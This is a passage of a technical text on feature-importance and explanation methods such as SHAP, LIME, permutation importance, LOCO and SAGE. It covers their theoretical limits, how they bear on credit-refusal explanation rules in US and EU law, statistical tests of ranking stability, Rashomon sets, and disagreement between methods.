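An example with one feature shows why. Our applicant has $x=2$, and half of the other applicants have $x=0$ and half have $x=4$. With only one feature, the SHAP value is her prediction minus the average prediction. Let model A rise in a straight line from 0 at $x=0$ to 3 at $x=3$, then fall to 2 at $x=4$. Model B is its mirror image, rising from 2 at $x=0$ to 3 at $x=1$, then falling to 0 at $x=4$. Both models predict 2 for her and 1 on average, so her SHAP value is 1 in both. But a small increase in $x$ raises her prediction under model A and lowers it under model B. The SHAP value depends on the predictions at 0 and 4, so it can be the same for two models that behave differently near $x=2$.

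The theorem is about the least favourable model, and the methods might do better on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, they prove that the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and tested how well each method could identify whether raising a feature by up to 10 percent of its range would raise the prediction more than lowering it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. LIME and the model's slope at the case could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

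The theorem doesn't apply to conditional SHAP when features are correlated, because the method is then not "linear" in the theorem's sense. The lender's model includes no function of the number of cards, but conditional SHAP still gives that feature a score of 1.6. Even so, conditional SHAP is hardly a better guide to what changing a feature would do, since it can give a large score to a feature the model doesn't use.

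Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would help, one can raise the income, run the model again and compare the predictions. This takes only a few predictions for one feature, but checking many combinations of features takes far more. A SHAP value still correctly gives a feature's share of the prediction's difference from the average, which is how it is defined.

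### Irrelevant features with high scores

Another criticism, from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), relies on a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

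The main example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. It returns 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are 0, the prediction is 0. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees that prediction, and no smaller set of features does, so feature 1 is irrelevant. But feature 1 has the largest SHAP value in absolute terms, at 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the other three.

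The features in this example are independent, so interventional and conditional SHAP give the same scores, and choosing between them doesn't help. If we know nothing about the case, the probability that the tree returns 1 is 3/16, and learning that feature 1 is 0 doubles it to 3/8. This increase counts toward feature 1's SHAP score, but it doesn't make the feature logically relevant, because feature 1 can no longer affect the prediction once we know the other three.

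Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62 percent of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger score than a relevant one in at least one case. That percentage overstates how common the problem is. Across more than a million cases, they counted about one such problem for every ten cases, and an irrelevant feature had the largest score of all in about one case in 630. These rates may not apply to most real models, which don't resemble random functions of four yes-or-no features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem exists for functions with any number of yes-or-no features.

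They concluded that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. That conclusion seems too strong, since it assumes that logical relevance is what people mean by importance. A doctor might reasonably want to know which facts make a diagnosis more likely, even if other facts later settle it. But the criticism is right if the user thinks a high score means the prediction depends on the feature in this case.

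Two later papers from the same line of research, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025), instead attribute the problems to $v(S)$, the value that SHAP assigns to a set of known features, and keep Shapley's rule for dividing the total. We could, for example, give a set the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the example above, features 2, 3 and 4 would then get 1/3 each, and feature 1 would get 0. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* notes that the proposed replacements are at least as hard to compute as the original.

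### Averaging SHAP values into a global ranking

Many analysts compute SHAP values for every case in a dataset, drop the minus signs and average them, which gives each feature one global score:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\phi_j(x_i)\big|$$

People often use this ranking in place of permutation importance, but the two measure different things. SHAP values are calculated from the model's predictions without the true outcomes, so averaging them shows how much a feature moves the predictions, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

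Suppose the outcome is $Y=x_1$, and an overfitted model has learned $f=x_1+x_5$, where $x_5$ is noise, independent of $x_1$ but with the same distribution. The average absolute SHAP value is about 0.80 for both features. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the squared error from 1 to 3, while shuffling $x_5$ leaves it at 1, so permutation importance is 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_5$. In Raskutti and colleagues' terms, averaged SHAP is about functional relevance and permutation importance is about risk.

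The rankings can differ even if the model is exactly right. For the lender's model, the average absolute conditional SHAP values are about 1.15 for debt, 0.80 for missed payments and 0.64 for cards. Conditional SAGE, which fills in missing features the same way, gives 2.72 for debt, 1.28 for cards and 1 for missed payments, so cards rank second instead of last.

Averaged SHAP can still be the better choice. An analyst who suspects that a model relies on a useless feature such as $x_5$ wants to see it near the top of the ranking, and permutation importance would not put it there. Averaged SHAP also works when the true outcomes aren't available yet, as with loans that run for another ten years. But permutation importance, LOCO and SAGE are better for finding out which features make the model accurate.

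### Credit refusals in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant a statement of specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for one. The statement must give the "principal reason(s)", not just say that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

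The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that uses a scoring system may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. It may also use another method that gives substantially similar results.

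If the score is a sum of separate terms, comparing our applicant with all applicants is the same calculation as interventional SHAP. This gives her 2 for debt and 1.5 for missed payments, so debt is the main reason. Applicants with a score of exactly 3, the highest that the lender accepts, have an average debt of 1.2 and average missed payments of 0.6. Compared with them, she gets 2 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.4 for debt and 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 for missed payments. In this comparison, her debt counts in her favour, and missed payments are the only reason for the refusal. The commentary allows both methods, so a lender can meet the requirement with either answer. The second comparison seems more useful to her, because it concerns the difference between refusal and approval.

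Conditional SHAP is hard to reconcile with this rule because it could give the number of cards as a reason, even though the lender never scored it. LIME is risky because its weights come from an approximation that may not match the model. She can use a counterfactual to decide what to do next, but the smallest change that would reverse the decision may not involve the principal reason for it. With a readable additive model, the lender can take the reasons directly from its terms.

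The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained in circulars published in 2022 and 2023 that these duties also apply to lenders who use complex algorithms. Circulars are guidance, which the bureau can withdraw without changing the regulation. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check that a circular is still in effect before relying on it. The duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on any circular because it comes from Regulation B.

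### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce the result.

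The explanation also has to be concise and intelligible. According to the court, a company can't meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it has to submit that information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

A list of SHAP values probably isn't enough under this ruling, because it shows how far each feature moved her score from the average but leaves out the procedure. The lender would at least have to add which data it used, where the threshold was and whom it compared her with. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual explanation or a rerun with changed inputs does this using the actual model. A surrogate, including the one that LIME fits,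 describes the principles of an imitation of the model, so it is a weak answer to a question about what the company actually applied.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system, a category that includes credit scoring. The organisation that made the decision has to explain the decision's main elements and "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". No explanation algorithm can describe that role, because it depends on what the staff did with the model's output. If a bank employee overruled the model or looked only at its score, the bank needs to tell the applicant. Interventional SHAP or the terms of an additive model could help explain the main elements, together with any facts the employee considered outside the model.

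Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and regulate high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal didn't change the date for Article 86, but the right it grants covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, so postponing the definition could leave that right with little practical effect until then. The right also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one. An applicant who wants reasons for an automated refusal therefore has a stronger claim under the data protection rules and the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling.

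## Checking whether a ranking can be trusted

Feature-importance software always returns a ranking, even when the data don't support one. An analyst can check the ranking by computing the scores on new data, measuring their sampling error, retraining the model and comparing methods. Each check can expose a problem that the earlier ones miss.

### Scores on data the model hasn't seen

Suppose a model has a single feature, which is pure noise, and predicts by copying the outcome of the training case with the closest value. Let the outcome have a variance of 1. On the training data, each case's closest match is itself, so the squared error is 0. Shuffling the feature gives each case the outcome of an unrelated case, which raises the error to 2. The noise feature's permutation feature importance (PFI) on the training data is therefore 2. On new cases, the copied outcome is unrelated to the true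 one both before and after shuffling, so the error is 2 both times and the PFI is 0.

A feature fails this check if it scores high on the training data and near zero on held-out data. The model uses the feature, but only to reproduce outcomes in the training data. The held-out loss in this example is a further warning, because predicting the average for everyone would have an error of only 1. If a model can't predict better than that, we can't use a ranking of its features to learn what predicts the outcome.

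Held-out data aren't always necessary. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) prove in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that if a class of models is simple enough for the size of the sample, the training data give a good estimate of PFI for every model in the class at once. The copying model is far too flexible for this result to apply. Since few analysts know whether their model is simple enough, it's safer to hold some data back.

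### Sampling error in the scores

A held-out score is still an estimate. It depends on how the shuffle turned out, which cases were in the test set and which were in the training set.

The shuffle is the easiest source of chance to deal with, because the analyst can repeat it and average the results. If the order of two features changes from one set of shuffles to the next, she needs more shuffles before comparing them. Fisher and colleagues eliminate this source of chance by pairing each case with the feature value of every other case, which takes 249,500 predictions for 500 test cases.

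She can measure the error that comes from the choice of test cases by looking at the loss for each case separately. For conditional importance, the conditional predictive impact test replaces the feature with a knockoff, records how much the loss rises on each test case, and tests whether the average rise is above zero. Suppose the average rise for a blood marker is 0.05 over 400 patients, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.8/√400 = 0.04, so a 95 percent interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.13. The interval includes zero, so she can't conclude from these patients that the model benefits from the marker. Burk and colleagues' software includes the test and a version for data that mix numbers and categories, which uses a sampler instead of knockoffs.

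The same approach works for LOCO, using the difference between the two models' losses on each case. The original LOCO proposal compares absolute errors case by case and uses a test that doesn't assume a normal distribution. Both tests treat the trained models as fixed. A small p-value shows that these particular models predict better with the feature, but the result could change if the analyst retrained them on other patients.

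To cover the training data as well, she can split the data many times, train a model on each split and compute the score each time. The obvious standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of splits, is too small. If each training set contains 90 percent of the cases, any two training sets have about 90 percent of their cases in common, so the scores are far from independent. Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in 2003. For $m$ splits whose scores have variance $s^2$, it gives

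$$\text{SE}^2=\left(\frac1m+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2$$

Burk and colleagues cite a recommendation to use 25 splits with 90 percent of the data for training. The bracket is then 1/25 + 1/9, or about 0.15, instead of the uncorrected 0.04, which almost doubles the standard error. A feature with an average score of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.3 would be 3 standard errors above zero without the correction and only 1.5 with it. More splits can't remove the 1/9 term, because they don't add patients.

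The correction is an approximation, and researchers have studied it mainly for PFI. Burk and colleagues let users apply it to every measure in their package, including LOCO and SAGE, but say that nobody has explicitly investigated how well it works for LOCO. They leave out the intervals that Covert and colleagues constructed for SAGE, because it is unclear how often those contain the true value.

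An analyst who tests a hundred useless features at the 5 percent level should expect about five false discoveries. Suppose she instead tests five features and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. Without a correction, four are significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps three. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features she declares important, which is usually enough for exploration. Holm's procedure keeps two and is a better choice for confirming a claim, because it limits the chance of even one false discovery. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure keeps only one. It limits the same share as Benjamini-Hochberg, but is valid however the tests depend on one another. If a feature is significant only before correction, she shouldn't report it as a finding.

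### Why the order needs its own test

Two scores can both be clearly above zero while their order is still uncertain. Suppose debt has a score of 0.50 and missed payments a score of 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.04. Both scores are at least ten standard errors above zero. But if the estimates are independent, the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of √(0.04² + 0.04²) = 0.057, so it is only 1.8 standard errors from zero.

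There is a second complication. The analyst picks out debt because it came first, and a feature is more likely to come first when its estimate is too high. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use a test that takes this selection into account. When the runner-up is the strongest challenger, the test comes down to requiring

$$\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\ \ge\ z_{1-\alpha/2}$$

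where $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$ are the two highest scores and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ their standard errors. At the 5 percent level, the threshold is 1.96, so debt isn't a verified winner.

To verify more of the ranking, the analyst tests the top feature against all the others, then the second against all those below it, and so on until a test fails. If the test fails at the fourth feature, she can report the first three ranks. If she only needs to know which features belong in the top five, in any order, she compares each of the five with each feature outside the group. An older approach by Neuhof and Benjamini corrects for comparing every pair of features (190 pairs for 20 features) and usually verifies fewer ranks.

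Goldwasser and Hooker tried their test on SHAP values, which software usually estimates from a random sample of feature subsets. They trained a neural network on the German Credit data, which cover 1,000 loan applicants and 20 features, and explained its predictions for 30 of them, 50 times each. At the 5 percent level, they couldn't verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the applicants. They could verify at most six ranks. The model and the applicant were the same every time, so the uncertainty came entirely from the sampling inside the explanation method. A lender that reports the top SHAP feature as the main reason for a refusal could therefore give a different reason if it ran the same software again.

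Drawing more samples fixes this problem. In the debt and missed payments example, about 23 percent more would be enough if the estimates stayed the same. But the analyst can't keep adding samples until the test succeeds, because each time she repeats the test is another chance of a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two remedies. One is a stricter test that remains valid however often she repeats it. The other is a procedure that discards the old samples for any pair it couldn't separate and draws new ones.

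The test assumes the scores are unbiased, normally distributed and independent, with known variances. Kernel SHAP breaks the independence assumption because it uses the same samples for every feature. In the experiments, the test's error rate still stayed within the chosen limit.

### Retraining and the Rashomon set

A model could pass all the tests so far even if its ranking would change completely when the analyst retrained it. Many different models often predict about equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

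Fisher and colleagues define a Rashomon set by choosing a class of models $\mathcal F$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\big\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathbb E[L(f)]\le \mathbb E[L(f_{\text{ref}})]+\epsilon\big\}$$

The reference could be a flowchart that an emergency room already uses. The set then contains every model in the class whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher than the flowchart's. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest importance of a feature across the models in this set. Fisher and colleagues normally measure importance by dividing the loss after shuffling by the loss before it, but they also consider the difference, which is PFI.

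Identical features are the extreme case. Let $x_1=x_2$, with a variance of 1, and let $Y=2x_1$. Every model of the form

$$f_b(x_1,x_2)=b\,x_1+(2-b)\,x_2$$

predicts perfectly. The PFI of a feature in a linear model is twice its squared coefficient times its variance, so

$$\mathrm{PFI}_1=2b^2,\qquad \mathrm{PFI}_2=2(2-b)^2$$

As $b$ goes from 0 to 2, the PFI of $x_1$ rises from 0 to 8, while that of $x_2$ falls from 8 to 0. (The ratio can't be used here because it would require dividing by a loss of zero.) As with the duplicated protein measurement, we can't determine which $b$ is right from any amount of test data. The range of PFI values also depends on the model class. If we allow negative coefficients, $b=5$ is just as accurate and gives $x_1$ a PFI of 50.

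The range of 0 to 8 means that a good model can omit either feature, but not both. If we shuffle the two columns together, so that they stay equal, the PFI of the pair is 8 for every value of $b$. The data therefore determine how much the pair matters, but not how to divide that importance between the two features.

The features don't have to be exact copies. Suppose their correlation is 0.99 and the outcome is still $2x_1$. The model $f_b$ now has a squared error of $0.02(2-b)^2$. If we tolerate an error of 0.02, which is half a percent of the outcome's variance, $b$ can be anything from 1 to 2, and the PFI of $x_1$ can be anything from 2 to 8.

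A narrow range is more informative. If the feature's highest importance among the good models is low, a hospital can stop measuring it and lose little accuracy, whichever good model it chooses later. If the lowest importance is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the feature. The ranking of two features fails the check when their ranges overlap so much that some good models rank one higher and some the other.

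Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, which ProPublica had alleged depends on race. They couldn't examine COMPAS itself, so they studied a broad class of flexible models that predict its scores. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This is stronger evidence than a single linear imitation of COMPAS would provide, but it assumes that at least one good model in the class relies on these features to the same degree as COMPAS.

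Computing the full range is difficult for complex models and remains an open problem for neural networks. Most analysts will have to retrain the model perhaps 20 times with different random seeds and count how often each pair of features changes places. This explores only part of the Rashomon set, and it can mislead if the training has no random element. XGBoost, for example, gives the same model for every seed if it uses all the rows and columns for each tree. The rankings will then be identical, which is no evidence that they are stable, so the analyst should resample the data as well.

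### No ranking can satisfy everyone

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if retraining a model changes which of two features scores higher, no single ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to every version of the model. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that model gives the first a higher score. It is *stable* if it stays the same for every retrained model, and *complete* if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

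To prove this, suppose model $f$ gives feature $j$ a higher score than feature $k$, and model $f'$ does the opposite. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say $j$ above $k$. A stable ranking must then keep that order for $f'$. But a ranking faithful to $f'$ must put $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts $k$ above $j$, the same argument applies to $f$. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

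In the example with identical features, the models with $b=1.5$ and $b=0.5$ are such a pair. The first gives $x_1$ a PFI of 4.5 and $x_2$ a PFI of 0.5, and the second swaps these values.

The theorem is true but hardly surprising, since no fixed order can match two models that disagree about a pair of features. In practice, we need to know how often models trained on real data disagree like this, and correlation alone doesn't make them do so. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in 32,581 loans from Lending Club, even though the borrower's age and the length of the credit history have a correlation of 0.86. Age contributed about three times as much as credit history, so retraining never reversed their order. A ranking becomes unstable when features are correlated *and* about equally important.

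Caraker and colleagues also derive how unequal the scores should be, but this requires further assumptions, including that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the model's trees split on it, and that whichever feature the first tree chooses keeps an advantage throughout training. For boosted trees and two features with correlation $\rho$, these assumptions imply that the favoured feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other, or 5.3 times when $\rho=0.9$. In their own simulations, the ratio of splits was only 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three. They call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction, but even that seems to overstate its accuracy at higher correlations. The theorem is unaffected because it doesn't use any of the extra assumptions.

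### How common unstable rankings are

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to see how often the problem occurs. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each one, changing only the random seed, and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values on the same cases. They then looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10 percent of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked at least one such pair in its less common order.

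By this standard, 52 of the 77 datasets, or 68 percent, were unstable. The share was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for those with 20 or more. Eight of the datasets were also tested with other training settings, and between 50 and 75 percent of them were unstable, depending on the settings.

The 68 percent figure counts datasets with at least one unstable pair of features, even if both are near the bottom of the ranking, so it doesn't show how often the top feature changes. A dataset with 100 features also has many more pairs than one with ten, and so more chances to be counted. Caraker and colleagues think the true share is higher, because an unstable pair can go undetected with only 20 models. But they put the survey's chance of detecting instability at 32 percent in one passage and about 60 percent in another, so it's hard to say how much higher.

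Rankings can be less stable in individual cases than on average. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nuclei, the worst perimeter and the worst area, have a correlation of 0.98. Their order of importance was close to random across 50 models, with a flip rate of 48 percent. If a researcher used one model to decide which was the more important predictor, the answer would depend mostly on the random seed. In a simulation of loan decisions with five correlated kinds of income, 43 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants got a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

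### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains perhaps 25 models with different seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages these scores over the models. For each pair of features, the analyst then divides the average difference in scores by its standard error and reports a tie if the absolute value of the result is below 1.96.

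In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the order of correlated features flipped 18.7 percent of the time with a single model and 3.7 percent with DASH. Resampling the data used to explain a single model left the rate almost unchanged, at 18.8 percent, because it measures only the uncertainty in that model's scores. That uncertainty can be small even when another model ranks the features completely differently.

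The number of models needed depends on how far apart the features are. If $\Delta$ is the true average difference between their scores and $\sigma$ its standard deviation across models, getting the order wrong at most 5 percent of the time takes about

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. This comes to 11 models if the difference is half a standard deviation. For the perimeter and area of the nuclei it is only about 0.15 standard deviations, which requires 120 models.

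Averaging over more models cannot meaningfully rank features that are truly interchangeable. In the example with identical features, the PFI of $x_1$ minus that of $x_2$ is $2b^2-2(2-b)^2=8(b-1)$. If training sets $b$ at random between 0 and 2, the average difference over 25 models is typically about 0.9 in size, and its sign is random. A ranking based on averages therefore needs a rule for ties.

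A tie can still mislead. Both features have an average PFI of 8/3, or about 2.67. Suppose the outcome also includes $1.2x_3$, where $x_3$ is independent of the other two. Its PFI is 2 × 1.2² = 2.88, so the averaged ranking puts $x_3$ first and the pair tied for second, although the pair has a joint PFI of 8. An analyst who finds a tie between correlated features should score them as a group before comparing them with other features.

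An averaged ranking describes what a training procedure tends to produce, which is useful to a scientist who wants a result that others can reproduce. But an applicant refused on the basis of one model needs the reasons from that model. Caraker and colleagues suggest that lenders could use the averaged ranking in their statements of reasons. This seems hard to reconcile with the American rule that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, because 24 of the 25 models in the average had no part in the decision. The lender should explain the model it used, and could add that an equally good model might have produced a different reason.

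### Keeping the whole distribution

A feature's average importance across good models can be the same whether every model uses it a little or half use it heavily and the other half ignore it. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) therefore keeps the full distribution of importance instead of averaging it.

They also found that model class reliance can itself be unstable. They took a simulated dataset with 124 cases, resampled it 500 times and computed the Rashomon set each time. The sets ranged in size from ten models to more than ten thousand. For one feature, the range of importance was −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst who had only the first resample would conclude that a good model can do without the feature, while one who had only the second would conclude that every good model needs it.

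Their remedy combines resampling with the Rashomon set. For each resample, they find all the good models and compute the share of them in which the feature's importance is at most $k$. They then average these shares over $B$ resamples:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{RID}}_j(k)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\#\{f\in\mathcal R_b:\ \phi_j(f)\le k\}}{\#\,\mathcal R_b}$$

Here $\mathcal R_b$ is the Rashomon set for resample $b$, and $\phi_j(f)$ is the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, by almost any measure. If the result is 0.3 at $k=0$, on average 30 percent of the good models get no benefit from the feature. Each resample has the same weight, so one with ten thousand good models counts no more than one with ten. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends the method because it accounts for both the many good models for one dataset and the changes in those models when the data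 change slightly.

This method covers many more models than DASH and shows how much they differ, but it is much harder to use because the analyst has to find every good model in a class. Donnelly and colleagues rely on software that can do this for small decision trees. For boosted trees or neural networks, retraining and averaging is more realistic.

Donnelly and colleagues prove that their distribution approaches the feature's importance in the data-generating process, assuming that models with nearly the right loss also have nearly the right importance scores. Identical features violate this assumption, because every $f_b$ has the right loss but the PFI of $x_1$ can be anything from 0 to 8. In that case, the distribution describes the ambiguity well but can't resolve it.

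### When methods disagree

The last check is to compute importance with another method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain individual predictions. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it made no sense to compare the scores directly, since a LIME weight and a SHAP value are different quantities. Instead, they compared the top features, the order of those features and the signs of their scores.

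Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into six measures. Four use only the top $k$ features in each explanation. *Feature agreement* is the share of these features that the two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* also requires a feature to have the same position in both, *sign agreement* requires the same sign, and *signed rank agreement* requires the same position and sign. The other two measures apply to any set of features the user chooses. They are the ordinary rank correlation and *pairwise rank agreement*, which is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

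The measures can differ widely for the same pair of explanations. For the loan applicant in the previous section, interventional SHAP ranked debt first, missed payments second and the number of cards third, while conditional SHAP gave the reverse order. With $k=2$, the only feature in the top two of both explanations is missed payments, which ranks second in both and has the same sign. All four top-$k$ measures are therefore 0.5, but the rank correlation is −1 and pairwise rank agreement is 0.

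Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on a model's slopes. They used COMPAS data on criminal defendants, the German Credit data, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but the comparison used the top five of only seven features. Any two such sets share at least three features, so the measure couldn't fall below 0.6.

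Disagreement was generally stronger for German Credit, which has 20 features, and stronger still for text. For the news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored whole patches of the picture, while two of the slope methods, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. A shortage of samples can't explain much of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, and they computed the Shapley values exactly for the COMPAS data.

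They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, and asked which one they would rely on. Participants who saw a disagreement chose Kernel SHAP in 67 percent of the cases where it was an option. Some gave the superficial reasons that Ewald and colleagues noted, but participants also often said that a method had better theory behind it, or that they mainly used LIME and SHAP for tabular data. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven had a personal rule of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The sample is small, but these answers don't suggest that practitioners have a shared procedure.

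Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, compared LIME and SHAP on models that predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas. They checked the rankings by changing features and seeing how the predictions changed. A feature is *necessary* to the extent that changing it alone changes the prediction, and *sufficient* to the extent that giving its value to other cases switches their predictions to match. In some cases, a feature that LIME or SHAP ranked higher was no more necessary or sufficient than those below it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree about them. This may spare users some confusion, but the agreement is then no longer independent evidence that either ranking is right.

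A more basic reply is that methods that answer different questions should disagree. Ewald and colleagues make this point about global scores, since no single score can measure more than one kind of association. It also applies to Krishna and colleagues' results, where the disagreement across their models for the COMPAS data was between slopes and contributions. The plain slope agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over slightly altered inputs. The slope multiplied by the feature's value agreed strongly with integrated gradients, which also measures a contribution relative to a reference case.

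Methods can disagree in this way even about a model that anyone can read. The lender's formula is 2 × debt + missed payments, and the applicant has a debt of 0.5 and missed payments of 2.2. Ranking by slope puts debt first (2 against 1) because it would change her score more per unit, but ranking by contribution puts missed payments first (2.2 against 1) because they account for more of the score she has. Both rankings are correct, so no test of accuracy could choose between them.

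When two methods are supposed to measure the same thing, a disagreement between them signals a problem. For example, LOCO should be about half of conditional importance if the loss is squared error and the models are good. If the two rank the features differently and sampling error can't explain the difference, the analyst should suspect the model that generates the replacement values or one of the predictive models.

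## Drawing conclusions about the world from a ranking

A ranking can pass every stability check and still describe only the model, but scientists usually want to know about the patients or the bicycle rentals themselves. Importance scores support conclusions about these only under certain conditions on the model's quality, the loss and how the features depend on one another.

### From the model to the data-generating process

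In a classical statistical model, each part stands for something in the world. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a researcher studying how language skills relate to mathematical skills in Portuguese schools. She fits a straight line to students' grades, which run from 0 to 20. The line predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a student with an average grade in Portuguese, and 0.77 more for each extra point in Portuguese. This 0.77 is the answer to her question, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. A neural network that uses all the recorded features predicts much better, with a squared error of 8.9 instead of 16.0, but no single weight in it corresponds to anything about the students.

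Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the network as a whole can still be informative, because training moves it towards the best possible predictor. The loss determines what that predictor is. For squared error, it is the average outcome among students with the same features. For absolute error it is the median, and for logarithmic loss it is the full set of probabilities. If the researcher could work out her answer from the best predictor $m$, she can estimate it from a good model. She wants the average mathematics grade $Y$ for each Portuguese grade $X_p$, which is

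$$\mathbb E[Y\mid X_p=x]=\mathbb E\big[m(X)\mid X_p=x\big]$$

So she takes the students with a given Portuguese grade and averages the network's predictions for them.

Her estimate contains one error because the network isn't $m$ and another because she has a limited number of students to average over. In this example, most of the uncertainty came from the network. Mathematics grades depended strongly on Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17, but the curve was very uncertain outside that range, where there were few students. The confidence intervals also assume that the learner finds $m$ on average over many training sets, and nobody can test that assumption.

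This approach rules out explanations that rely on unrealistic cases. An auditor may want to know what a model predicts for a January day at 30 degrees, but a scientist cannot learn anything about January from that prediction.

### What a score implies

Ewald and colleagues prove what several importance scores imply about the data-generating process. Their result for conditional feature importance (CFI) needs the fewest assumptions. Suppose a marker carries no information about a disease beyond what the other markers give. If we replace its values with draws from its distribution given the other markers, the joint distribution of markers and disease stays the same, so no model's expected loss changes. A nonzero CFI therefore implies a conditional association, even if the model predicts poorly. This holds only if the replacements come from the correct conditional distribution, which is hard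 to guarantee.

Shuffling a marker breaks its links with both the disease and the other markers, and a nonzero permutation importance (PFI) could come from either break. To conclude that the marker is associated with the disease, we have to assume that it is independent of the other markers among patients with the same disease status. Overall independence isn't enough. In the XOR example, the two coins are independent and neither alone is associated with $Y$, yet both have a positive PFI in a perfect model. The assumption fails there because, once we know $Y$, each coin determines the other.

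LOCO and SAGE compare the performance of different models, and a difference may only mean that one of them is poor. Suppose $x_1$ and the outcome are independent, each with variance 1, and a bad model predicts $f=x_1$. Its squared error is 2, while always predicting the average gives 1, so the SAGE score of $x_1$ is −1 even though $x_1$ has no association with the outcome. This is why the results for LOCO and SAGE require models that are optimal for the loss.

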